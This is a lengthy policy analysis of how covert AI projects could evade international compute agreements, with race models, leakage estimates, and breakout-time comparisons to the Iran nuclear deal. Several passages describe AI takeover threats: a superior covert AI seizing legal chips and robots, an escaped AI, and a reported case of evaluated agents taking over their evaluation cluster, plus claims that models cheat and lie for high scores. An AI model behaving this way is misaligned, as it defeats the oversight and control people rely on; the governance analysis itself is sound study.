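Published research could save a covert project more work over time than any single stolen model. If public methods kept cutting the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a project with 500,000 H100e that adopted all of them would be as capable after four years as one with 40 million H100e and today's methods. Published papers now offer less than this because the leading companies keep many methods secret, though the innovations that Barnett studied were all public.

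The methods are hard to keep secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists and identified 44 ways for an idea to leak. Code and documents are stored on many computers, and people remember the ideas. Some specialists said that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They thought that even the least capable attackers could plausibly get secrets from people.

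The RAND report describes five levels of security. The lowest two are close to good industry practice, and the third adds measures such as formal classification and programmes to detect disloyal staff. At the top two levels, researchers would work in isolated, shielded facilities, with government-style vetting and restrictions on their travel and communication. Companies might need government help to reach these levels, and doing so would slow their work.

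A stolen method is of little use without chips, data and engineers who can make it work. Experienced researchers know practical details that papers leave out, so hiring one can save months of trial and error. Lohn likewise argues that chipmaking machines are hard to build from stolen designs and even harder to keep running without experienced engineers. He warns that this protection against theft is weakening because companies are writing down their staff's knowledge for AI agents to use, and spies can copy those records.

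Lohn says the Chinese government has attracted AI researchers through programmes such as Thousand Talents and coerced others through Operation Fox Hunt, but he gives no numbers for either. He thinks unwelcoming American policies have helped China, and he recommends easier visas for foreign students and researchers.

One reader of MIRI's proposal suggested that a drug cartel, like a government, could hire researchers who had lost their jobs under a ban. A MIRI researcher replied that this was a real problem, but that few people had the necessary skills. The researcher added that most of these people would face strong social pressure to refuse, and that governments would disrupt recruitment as they do with terrorist groups.

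### Should frontier research be public?

Plan A would give covert projects much of this research. Under its "total research transparency", frontier companies would publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experimental results. Members of the public could buy computing time in the research data centres to run their own experiments on the latest models. The weights, some training data and a little other sensitive information would stay secret.

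The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares this with two more restrictive arrangements. Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a guarded site but could go home, and auditors would publish edited reports. Under algorithmic security, neither the researchers nor the auditors could leave or communicate with the outside. The AI Futures Project gives very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each arrangement, and says its members are not security experts.

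The table shows how much a covert project could gain under these guesses if transparent projects made their algorithms 100 times more efficient. It measures the leaked share of that progress on a logarithmic scale, so a 50 percent leak would give the covert project a tenfold gain.

| Arrangement | Share that leaks | Covert project's gain | Equivalent of 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 22-fold | 11 million |
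| Filtered transparency | 47% | 9-fold | 4.4 million |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.9-fold | 950,000 |

Filtered transparency would reduce a covert project's gain by more than half, but it would still help the project a great deal. Algorithmic security would work much better, but it would require confining researchers for as long as their secrets mattered.

The AI Futures Project accepts the larger leak from publication because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. If only governments and a few companies could see the evidence, officials would depend on advice from the companies they were regulating. Publishing it would let outside scientists find mistakes and hidden violations. It would also weaken a company's incentive to look for risky new methods, since competitors would see them immediately.

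Ajeya Cotra argues for openness based on her experience at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models. In Planned Obsolescence, she describes a months-long investigation of risks at several AI companies. METR had to justify each piece of information it wanted to publish, and the companies could redact their answers. METR could not simply ask a company to describe its whole training process. A friend compared this to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners if they knew of any unlocked doors.

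Cotra writes that total research transparency would let outsiders notice dangers they had not thought to ask about, and would make it almost trivial to check whether a company followed an agreed rule. She recognises that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects governments to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

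A critic warned in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement that open research could make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. The critic wants governments to treat advanced AI research more like nuclear weapons research. Researchers would need security clearances, and sharing their results without permission would be a serious crime. American and Chinese officials would work in each other's laboratories.

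Those officials would tell both governments about any breakthrough, so another commenter objected that either government could then use it in secret. The critic agreed the outcome would still be terrible, but thought any delay gave humanity more time. The disagreement depends partly on who is likely to cheat, because the two governments that would share the secrets could probably also hide the most chips.

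Secrecy has other drawbacks. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that it could make AI systems more opaque, and that strict measures against spies could drive scientists away from the more conscientious projects. But governments could not make research secret again after publishing it, which is a good reason to be cautious at first about publishing the methods that would help a covert project most. They could still release those methods later.

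### Favouring progress that needs many chips

Under Plan A, governments would also try to leave less for a covert project to copy by slowing the search for better algorithms and getting most new capability from larger training runs. Suppose transparent projects wanted a 1,000-fold gain from algorithms and chips together. If a hundredfold came from algorithms, a 67 percent leak would give a covert project a 22-fold gain, as in the table. If only tenfold came from algorithms, the same leak would give it less than a fivefold gain.

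Governments could also favour algorithms that are hard to copy or that help only at large scale. Huge collections of practice tasks, or software built for a particular kind of chip, are harder to pass on than a new model design, which can spread in a short paper.

Nobody in this debate has offered a reliable way to identify such algorithms in advance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, but they measured this years after the transformer was invented. A regulator would have to predict such growth for an idea nobody had yet tried in a large model. The scale needed for a large advantage would also have to be beyond the reach of a covert project with hundreds of thousands of chips.

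Even a general slowdown in algorithmic progress may be hard to enforce. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company improving its model with a new training dataset that its own regulator had approved. In this scenario, European and American companies had copied the change by the time American officials understood it. The commenter doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and expected the companies most willing to bend the rules to benefit. Plan A does not rely on openness alone to slow progress. According to another commenter, a co-author conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

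### Restricting research and researchers

MIRI's draft would prohibit research on better algorithms, which it classes as Restricted Research. A company such as OpenAI could keep selling products based on existing models, but American and Chinese auditors inside the company would check that it wasn't developing better ones. MIRI compares these auditors to the two government inspectors stationed at every American nuclear power plant. Inspectors who monitor AI chips might also extend their code checks from medium-sized training runs to all AI work on those chips.

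MIRI's author guesses that algorithmic progress would fall to a third of its current rate without the top 500 researchers, but calls both figures "uncertain gut estimates". At that rate, a hundredfold improvement would take almost 13 years instead of a little over four.

Monitoring 500 people seems manageable, especially if governments helped them find other work. Monitoring would make them harder for a covert project to hire, but the project could still recruit from the about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences and the millions more who have basic technical knowledge of AI. MIRI has not yet precisely defined Restricted Research or decided how to verify the ban. Without a precise definition, an auditor could not reliably tell whether an engineer who made an existing model cheaper to run was improving a product or breaking the agreement.

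## Whether transparent projects can stay ahead

Leaked methods and stolen models speed up a covert project, but it succeeds only if it reaches a dangerous capability before anyone finds it and before transparent projects can neutralise its advantage. If others have a 20 percent chance of finding the project each year, it has about a 51 percent chance of staying hidden for three years and an 11 percent chance for ten.

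### A simple model of the race

The model here measures progress in years of work at the speed of the leading companies just before the agreement. Suppose a dangerous capability is D of these years away. The covert project's own research covers c of them in each calendar year. Transparent projects cover g, which is the pace the agreement allows, and a share f of their progress reaches the covert project through publication, theft or distillation. The covert project then needs

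T = D / (c + f × g)

calendar years. If p is the yearly chance of discovery, the project is still hidden at the end with probability (1 − p)^T. Transparent projects reach the same capability after D/g years and may need B more years to turn it into working defences. The covert project wins if it is still hidden and T is less than D/g + B. Under a halt g is zero, so transparent projects never get there and discovery is the only protection.

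| Input | Strong enforcement | Weak enforcement | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a dangerous capability, D | 1 year | 1 year | Plan A scenario |
| Hidden chips | 500,000 H100e | 1.5 million H100e | Plan A scenario; median that a reader of its supplement reports |
| Covert project's own pace, c | 1/14 | 1/6 | Sixfold slowdown for a tenfold cut in chips |
| Yearly chance of discovery, p | 20% | 5% | Invented |
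| Pace under paced scaling, g | 1/10 | 1/10 | Plan A's ten-year delay |
| Share of progress that leaks, f | 22% | 22% | The AI Futures Project's guess of 67% for algorithms, if a third of progress is algorithmic (invented) |
| Time to build defences, B | 0 | 0 | Invented |

The values of c measure the hidden chips relative to the roughly 15 million H100e that the leading companies would have had before the deal. These inputs give the following results for the four cases.

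| Case | Covert project needs | Chance it is still hidden then | Transparent projects need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, strong enforcement | 14 years | 4% | Never arrive |
| Halt, weak enforcement | 6 years | 74% | Never arrive |
| Paced scaling, strong enforcement | 10.7 years | 9% | 10 years |
| Paced scaling, weak enforcement | 5.3 years | 76% | 10 years |

Enforcement matters far more than the choice between a halt and paced scaling. With weak enforcement, the covert project has about a three in four chance of winning under either design. Under paced scaling, though, transparent projects would be about halfway to the dangerous capability when the covert project reached it, and would have better tools for responding than they would after a halt.

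With strong enforcement, leaked ideas let the covert project finish three years sooner under paced scaling than under the halt, which doubles its chance of finishing undetected. But the transparent projects finish eight months before it does. If they can build defences in that time, the covert project's chance of winning falls to zero. If defences take longer, its chance is 9 percent, and the halt looks safer.

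Chip failures would help the halt further. Suppose 10 percent of the hidden chips fail each year and the project cannot replace them. In the strongly enforced halt, its research would slow as it lost chips, and it would never get more than 87 percent of the way to a dangerous capability. Under paced scaling, published ideas would keep arriving and it would finish in about 16 years. At a failure rate of 3 percent, it would finish even under the halt, in about 17 years. Since nobody has good estimates of the failure rate, we cannot tell from the model whether a small hidden project would ever finish.

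### Plan A's case for a chance below 10 percent

In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, China attempts a covert project, hiding its 500,000 H100e when the deal begins in 2029. By early 2030 the inspection system is in place, and the leading companies are about a year short of when a race would have produced superintelligence.

One reader inferred from the branch that the covert project would match the best human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. The reader was baffled that a year of work would take the covert project more than ten years, even though the transparent projects would be publishing nearly all their insights. One of the scenario's authors replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and the covert project would have very little of it. The author agreed that how much algorithmic progress leaks was a further question.

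These dates match the model's 14 years for a project working alone. If the slowdown were 60-fold, the figure obtained by comparing the covert project with all the world's research chips, the covert project would instead succeed in 2090. The slowdown in the model also comes from the AI Futures Project, so the match shows only that that group's published figures are roughly consistent with one another.

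Alexander reports a similar result in Astral Codex Ten. He writes that, by the project's calculation, an intelligence explosion on the hidden chips would take "somewhere north of a decade". He concludes that the parties should get what they want from the deal before then. In the scenario they do so by 2040, when humans give the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers to AI systems they have shown to be aligned. On the branch's dates, a covert project would be four years too late even if nobody had found it.

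The scenario's authors also expect the search to improve. By 2040 they are very confident that no covert project exists, because governments have lie detectors and privacy-preserving audits. The author who answered the reader was less sure about detection without these tools, but still thought others would very likely find a project of this size.

For these reasons, the branch puts the covert project's chance of victory below 10 percent and concludes that it would not be worth attempting, according to a passage a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog. The chance would be zero if both sides kept to the expected dates, so the estimate presumably reflects uncertainty about how fast each would advance.

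The growth of the legal chip stock helps transparent projects without slowing the covert one. It lets them advance by using more chips, an approach a covert project cannot copy, and gives them many more AI workers.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a reason to think that a fixed stock of chips is a severe handicap. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task an AI model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. In the paper's model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of the time horizon. Within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, it found an approximately linear relationship between the logarithms of training computation and time horizon. Taken literally, this would mean that a project with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop improving. That seems too strong for a covert project,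 which could take ideas from outside and might eventually use AI systems to do its research.

The reader who quoted the passage was not persuaded that China would stay honest. The reader argued that if slowing America is a goal in itself, China wins by signing the deal and cheating, however the covert project turns out. Slowing America is a good reason for China to sign, but America slows down whether or not China cheats. The covert project adds only a small chance of victory, and its discovery could end the American restraint that China wanted. The objection is stronger if Chinese leaders think others would tolerate a violation, or if they value victory so highly that a 5 or 10 percent chance is worth the risk.

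### How the estimate could be too low

The 9 percent in the strongly enforced case is based on every project having a 20 percent chance of discovery each year. A government trying to win would probably be careful. At the 5 percent yearly chance assumed earlier for careful projects, it would have a 49 percent chance of staying hidden for the 14 years it needs under a halt, compared with 4 percent in the table. A government deciding whether to cheat would consider its own chance, which could be far above the average.

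Uncertainty about speed also raises the estimated chance of success. The AI Futures Project's range for the effect of fewer chips implies that the covert project might be 6 to 22 times slower than the leading companies were. With a 20 percent chance of discovery each year, the project would have a 26 percent chance of staying hidden long enough if it were 6 times slower, and less than a 1 percent chance if it were 22 times slower. If 6, 14 and 22 were equally likely, the average would be about 10 percent, more than twice the figure for 14 alone. A central estimate of speed gives too low a chance of success because most of that chance comes from the faster cases.

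The inflow of ideas may be the least reliable input. 80,000 Hours puts China's best models about six months behind the American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power. By the sixfold rule, a developer working alone with a sixteenth of the chips would advance almost nine times more slowly and fall more than ten months further behind every year. To keep the gap steady, Chinese companies would have to get about 88 percent of their progress from outside.

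This comparison is rough because national totals are a poor guide to how many chips the best company in each country uses, and the sixfold rule is an estimate for a period when AI does most of the research. Chinese companies can also publish, sell their models and rent chips abroad, advantages a covert project would lack, and 80,000 Hours argues that they could not keep up without American help. Still, a 22 percent leak looks optimistic compared with what has happened so far. With an 88 percent leak, the covert project in the strongly enforced case of paced scaling would finish in a little over six years, well before the transparent projects, and would have a 25 percent chance of still being hidden.

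There is also a limit to how slowly transparent projects can go. They stay ahead only if

g × (1 − f) > c

Transparent projects stay ahead only if the part of their progress that does not leak exceeds what the covert project achieves by itself. The more chips an evader hides, the less transparent projects can slow down without losing the lead. With 500,000 hidden H100e, they would have to make a year's worth of progress within about 11 years, so Plan A's ten-year delay is just short enough. With 1.5 million, they would have less than five years.

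This creates a problem for a variant in which governments restrict chips heavily and let algorithmic progress continue. One supporter, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, thinks it would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests that it would be easier to enforce. But if nearly all progress came from published algorithms and 67 percent of it leaked, even a covert project with 500,000 H100e would overtake any transparent project that took more than about five years to make the last year's worth of progress. The variant would then depend on finding the covert project, as a halt does.

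Plan A's transparent projects stop in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts and stay there for several years, which gives the covert project time to catch up. On the branch's dates, the covert project would still be three years short of that level in 2040, when the transparent projects move on. But an unexpected delay in alignment research before the handover to aligned AI would help anyone cheating. If the research took until 2045, the covert project would pass the transparent projects before they moved on. Alexander says that humanity could wait until 2100 for superintelligence if necessary, but he means after the handover, when defection is much less of a danger.

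Cheaper computing would weaken all of these estimates. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog expects analogue hardware to gain ground from about 2030 to 2035 and eventually run today's largest models on 20 watts. That is speculative, but a covert project could use such hardware without appearing in any count of AI chips. Alexander accepts that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, any agreement would have to rest on trust.

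### Why hidden chips matter more under a halt

Under a halt, no lawful project keeps advancing to stay ahead of a covert one. In the comments on the announcement, a member of the AI Futures Project's team argued that 100,000 hidden GPUs would bring little geostrategic advantage under Plan A but might bring a significant one under a shutdown. By 2040 in Plan A, anyone with 100,000 chips would be competing with expert-level AI running on many more. At 50 percent yearly growth, there would be more than 100,000 legal H100e for each hidden one after ten years. Under a shutdown, everyone else would have at best the models of 2030, so a covert project would need to improve on them only slightly to have the most capable AI in the world.

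The team member was responding to a proposal to go beyond a halt and destroy the chip supply chain, including the factories and their machines. Under MIRI's draft, the chips would survive, so the other parties could restart their own projects if they found a violator in time. They couldn't restart without chips, though the violator would also find it harder to replace its own.

The commenter who made the proposal replied that in a world with the will to dismantle the industry, neither the United States nor China would want to attempt a covert project, because both would be afraid of AI, and that nobody else could hide 100,000 chips. The commenter also thought that chips mostly break after about five years. If half of them failed every five years, 100,000 would shrink to 25,000 in a decade, and the project would have no factory to steal more from.

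Another commenter disputed the first point, arguing that each government could gain power by building a more dangerous AI than the two would choose together, so each has an incentive to cheat. Greater fear would lead them to agree on a lower limit, but they would be tempted to cheat on that limit too. The first commenter replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when cheating would serve them better. Both have a point, but an agreement that relies on good faith is more fragile than Plan A, which is designed to hold even if each side cheats as much as it can.

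The commenter's best argument is that the growth keeping the transparent projects ahead under Plan A would also leave more for a successful cheater to seize. Unless a secret AI could build invincible weapons from almost nothing, it would need robots, factories and more chips, and building them would be conspicuous in a country that had none. Under Plan A they would already exist. A covert project with a smarter AI than anyone else's could try to take control of a few percent of the legal chips and connect its AI to robots and drones that other people had built.

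The claim that 100,000 chips would matter little under Plan A has a serious weakness, because it assumes that the covert project's AI is no better than everyone else's. If its AI is much better, the project could expand beyond its hidden chips. Plan A would guard its data centres heavily, but mainly to contain AI systems of about human level, and Alexander says the same precautions would not contain a true superintelligence.

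Supporters of a halt also object that transparent projects can cause the catastrophe themselves. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself, compares the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He argues that current training methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. His main example is the 2026 Hugging Face hack, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster running their evaluation. An inspector looking for hidden chips would have had no reason to worry about that test, because a well-known company was running it.

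Paced scaling would be much more careful than the race Christiano describes. But even if it cut his 50 percent risk tenfold, the remaining 5 percent would be higher than the 4 percent chance that a covert project succeeds under a strongly enforced halt. The comparison is only illustrative, and it makes the halt look safer than it is, because people will face much of the same danger when they start building AI again. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip industry thinks people would handle that danger better after a century of political progress. The AI Futures Project replies that a long pause will probably break down before then, and that the world would have learned less from studying advanced AI.

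One team member called the dismantling proposal "plausibly as good or better" than Plan A. The same person said the project has a model of AI progress and hidden sites meant to represent such situations, and that the result was not obvious either way. That is a fair position, since the two designs differ little under strong enforcement.

### What a lead can protect against

The argument for paced scaling assumes that more capable transparent projects could counter a covert one. They could use their AI to search for it, combining satellite images, financial records and intercepted messages. They could find and repair weaknesses in software before a covert AI exploited them, and develop vaccines or other defences against weapons it might design. They would also have many more AI workers for military planning. But someone has to put the AI to these uses, and governments and companies have to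 install the repairs and manufacture the vaccines.

A lead can also provide time and bargaining power. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead over China for both reasons. They list technologies that help society withstand AI-driven disruption as a separate goal, which makes sense because a country can have the best AI in the world and still run its hospitals on old software.

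How much protection a lead gives depends on the covert project's goal. If the goal is economic or military dominance, the project needs better AI than its rivals have, and a large lead by transparent projects would probably stop it. But a project that aims to cause a great deal of damage only needs AI capable of doing so. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is no less dangerous because a better model exists elsewhere. The better model helps only by giving people warning of what is coming and time to prepare.

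In cybersecurity, that time can be short. Anthropic's Mythos raised national security concerns in 2026, and 80,000 Hours says that China is expected to have an equally good model within months. If the lead is six months, defenders have that long to fix the weaknesses such a model could find. Under Plan A's central dates, they would have about eight years between the first transparent expert-level AI and the covert project's version. But if leaks were as heavy as those that Chinese companies seem to benefit from today, the covert project could reach expert level first.

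A covert project could also lose control of its own AI. It would have few outside experts to check its work and a strong reason to hurry, so an accident seems more likely than in a transparent project of similar capability. An escaped AI that was behind the frontier might be containable if transparent projects had spent years studying similar systems. Under a halt, nobody would have that experience, though the AI might be able to reach fewer networks and robots.

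The AI Futures Project itself doubts that leads are safe to rely on, and says on the scenario's front page that it does not expect the winner of an unrestricted race to be far ahead. It still fears that a small group could take over the world if it alone controlled superintelligence for some months. Both could be true, since a few months may be a long time once AI is improving itself. But then the model's eight-month margin would be decisive for whichever side held it, and the estimates of the inputs are not nearly accurate enough to tell which side that would be.

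Daley argues that monitoring that reduces the risk of surprise appeals to both sides if a small lead is temporary, but that the side that expects to win has little reason to accept monitoring if a large enough lead brings lasting dominance. Plan A needs leads to be powerful enough for transparent projects to neutralise a covert one, but more powerful leads also give governments more to gain by cheating.

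## Setting limits that leave time to react

If negotiators set a lower ceiling on permitted AI development, a covert project has more work to do before its result is dangerous, and everyone else has more time to notice. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran applied this idea to uranium.

### A year's warning from Iran

For a nuclear programme, breakout time usually means the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. *Decoding the Iran Nuclear Deal* (Samore, 2015) defines that amount as 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The White House, in *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and at least 12 months under it.

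The deal reached that figure by limiting Iran's centrifuges, uranium stock and enrichment level together. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, of which only 5,060 could enrich uranium, all of them the oldest model. If breakout time rises in proportion as centrifuges are removed, this cut alone would lengthen it from two or three months to between 7 and 11. Iran also had to reduce its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and enrich to no more than 3.67 percent. Its previous stock was enough, with further work, for eight to ten bombs. The new limit was about a quarter of what one bomb needs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Section 3*, so Iran would have had to make most of the material from scratch. The centrifuge limits were to last 10 years and the stock limits 15.

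The one-year figure was approximate. It left out the time needed to design and build the bomb itself, as the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* points out, so the real margin was longer. But it also seems to have been based on Iran using its declared plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* says Iran would more likely use covert plants, since inspectors would almost certainly notice a breakout at a declared one.

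After the deal broke down, Iran built up its stock and ran better centrifuges. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that by May 2025, American military intelligence put the breakout time at "probably less than one week". The Congressional Research Service (2022) had already explained that going back to the old limits would not restore the full year, because Iran would keep what it had learned from operating the better machines.

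### A margin of two to three years for AI

A proposal published online in September 2026 would set the permitted ceiling for AI in the same way. Governments would ask how long a skilled, well-resourced team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. A model would count as dangerous if it could improve itself without human help, or could help someone carry out a biological attack.

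The target is a breakout time of at least two to three years. The author thinks large institutions may need a year to react, and wants a wide margin because AI progress is hard to predict. If the real breakout time turned out to be a third of the target, a three-year target would still leave a year, while a one-year target would leave only four months.

A ceiling leaves enough time only if

breakout time > detection lag + response time

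The covert project in the Plan A scenario has 500,000 H100e and advances about 14 times more slowly than the leading companies did before the deal. If the ceiling is set one year of work short of danger at the companies' old pace, the project's breakout time is 14 years. If the other parties need one year to stop the project once they find it, they have 13 years to find it. With a 20 percent chance of finding it each year, they would fail only about 5 percent of the time, so this ceiling leaves enough time to react.

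Suppose the ceiling allows models that are only three months short of danger. The breakout time falls to three and a half years, so the others have two and a half years to find the project. They would be too late in 57 percent of cases, so the ceiling fails.

A government could also break out openly, by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. This would be detected almost immediately, but the project would move much faster than a covert one. If China still had 9 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2029, it could use about 18 million H100e, slightly more than the leading companies would have had before the deal. It would need about a year under the first ceiling and three months under the second, and the other parties to the deal would have to respond within that time.

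The September proposal's target fits this open breakout best. Its author believes the leading companies are one to two years from AI that fully automates its own improvement, so a margin of two to three years would mean giving up some existing models or chips. The author thinks a stricter limit on one could allow a looser limit on the other. For example, allowing GPT-6 might leave the same breakout time as allowing an older model, Fable 5.0, with twice as many chips per owner.

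A breakout time of two to three years would be too short for other parties to react to a covert project. None of the well-documented treaty violations, from Soviet anthrax to CFC-11, led other parties to act in less than about three years. But a ceiling that holds back a well-equipped team for three years would hold back a project with few chips for much longer. A target for breakout time is therefore of little use unless it specifies how many chips the violator is assumed to have.

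### Why AI is harder to keep at a distance

Existing AI models already help researchers build their successors, whereas Iran's enriched uranium did not make its centrifuges spin faster. Suppose the path to a dangerous capability has five equal steps, and each new model halves the time needed for the next, so that they take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 months. A ceiling 60 percent of the way along would leave governments only three months to react. To have two years, they would have to set it less than a tenth of the way along.

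Uranium has a milder version of this problem, since material that is already highly enriched needs little further work. But engineers can calculate how much work remains, which nobody can do for AI. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training.

Uranium is also easier to take back than a trained model. Iran shipped 25,000 pounds of it abroad. By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above their proposed limit by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The draft agreement would not recall these models, but it would prohibit training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP, to prevent large improvements. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in about ten weeks at the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, which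 is based on 8-bit arithmetic instead of the slower 16-bit kind. Enforcing even this rule would therefore depend partly on finding small clusters.

### Deleting existing models

The September proposal goes further and suggests that companies destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 from OpenAI and Mythos and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic. It describes this as a "gut instinct", but there is a reason for it. The public can use these models but not download them, so deleting a few sets of files could move everyone's starting point back. Other developers could also no longer distill the models.

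Deleting the companies' models could move the starting point back only as far as the best open-weight models, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind. In an open breakout, that would add a few months at most, because the companies' staff would remember how they trained the deleted models and would still have the chips. A covert project working 14 times slower than the leading companies would need seven to nine extra years to close the same gap.

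That gain disappears if the covert project has kept a copy, and nobody could prove that it hadn't, because even a trillion-parameter model fits on a single drive. A government that planned to cheat would keep its weights, while honest governments would lose theirs and the useful tools that depend on them, including models that could find software weaknesses before attackers do.

Deleting the weights would still help against thieves who had not yet obtained a copy. Keeping them at a few guarded sites would provide some of the same protection and let governments change their minds later. In either case, it would be safer to calculate the breakout time by assuming that a cheating government has the best model its companies ever trained.

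### How a limit on computation weakens

Numerical limits are common in arms control. A 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a fixed amount of energy. A FLOP limit weakens over time because algorithmic progress lets developers do more with the same computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP t years from now can achieve what would take 10^24 × r^t FLOP today.

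| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after three years | Limit needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2-fold | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 6-fold | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 9-fold | 7.3 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^21 |

If training efficiency triples each year, developers could train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 within MIRI's limit after about 15 months. If it grows sixfold each year, governments that wanted to hold capability constant for three years would have to lower the limit to less than half the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft begins to require approval. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could reach that lowered limit in a little over three days.

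The rate itself is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central estimate of sixfold. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests, and assumed that

C = k × log F + b

C is a model's capability and F is the computation used to train it. The slope k measures how much extra computation helps, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family used the same methods throughout. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to cutting the computation needed for a given capability by a factor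 of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

Small changes in k make a large difference. Taken separately, the three families give yearly gains of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold, and the full range is from no gain to 50-fold. The central estimate is 9-fold if we track the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models.

Ho and colleagues also estimate that algorithmic progress would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year if training computation stayed fixed. Frontier capability has been rising by 0.55 units a year. A fixed FLOP limit without restrictions on research might therefore allow progress at about half the recent pace, though a shortage of large experiments could slow algorithmic progress.

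Algorithmic gains also seem to be smaller in small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that for runs of 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, or about 1.35-fold a year. If that pattern holds at larger scales, the limit on unmonitored runs would weaken more slowly than the limit on the largest runs.

Research restrictions would lower all these rates. A MIRI researcher guesses that progress would fall to a third of its current pace without the top 500 researchers. At that pace, a threefold yearly gain would become 1.4-fold, the rate in the first row of the table. A sixfold gain would become 1.8-fold, and after three years the limit would allow the equivalent of 6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2.2 × 10^26.

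### Lowering the limit later

Governments could also lower the limit as methods improve. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the FLOP limits at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. Inspectors' code checks on medium-sized runs would help show when a change was needed.

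The September proposal would allow more drastic adjustments. If someone leaked a method that made training 20 percent more efficient, the authority might order companies to delete the best permitted model and go back to the one before it. If someone published the weights of a model above the ceiling, the authority would lower the limit on how many chips each owner could have. Reducing the number of chips seems the better response to both problems, since owners could switch them back on if the authority had overreacted.

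Lowering a limit is politically harder than raising one, because companies lose something they already have. Governments have accepted such losses before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, but it listed the ships by name, so governments knew what they were giving up when they signed. With an adjustable AI ceiling, they would have to accept losses that nobody could specify in advance. A government could also abuse the system if a rival had the best permitted model, by anonymously leaking a better training method to get the limit lowered and that model deleted.

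The two governments could avoid a new dispute each time by writing a falling limit into the agreement, for example one cut to a third every year unless both agreed to keep it unchanged. A deadlock would then leave the stricter limit in place, whereas under MIRI's draft it would restore the looser one. The schedule could still be wrong. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, the largest permitted training run would have eight times as much effective compute after three years as at the start.

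Paced scaling has an advantage here, because governments can respond to unexpectedly fast progress by postponing the next increase once they notice it. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the speed of AI progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations where nothing had changed. Under a halt, the authority would have few new models to test, so it would know even less about how fast AI was progressing.

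### A shadow project

Some critics of MIRI's draft argue that after years without frontier research, nobody would know what a hidden team could have achieved. One suggestion is for the international authority to run a closely supervised shadow project, using only as many chips as it thinks a covert project might have.

A MIRI researcher who discussed the idea of a shadow project was undecided. Such a project resembles a company hiring people to test its security by breaking into its computer systems, and knowing nothing about a possible rival becomes more worrying as a halt stretches into decades. But the shadow project might itself build the AI that the agreement is meant to prevent, and the researcher sometimes thinks of the idea as proposing that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff". If international supervision could make such work safe enough, there would be little need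 for a halt. The researcher would leave the decision to the negotiators.

A shadow project would also have to move faster than a covert one to give any warning. With the same number of chips, it would reach each result at about the same time, or later if the covert project had started first. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in chips slows progress sixfold. At that rate, doubling the chips would speed up the work about 1.7 times, so a shadow project with twice as many chips could finish in about 8 years what would take the covert one 14. But it would then face the danger six years sooner, and its methods could leak to the covert project.

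A narrower version seems more defensible. The shadow project could measure how far a small team can improve algorithms with few chips, and stop well before its models could take over the research. That would improve the authority's estimate of the breakout time, but only for the early stage, before AI began to speed up the research.

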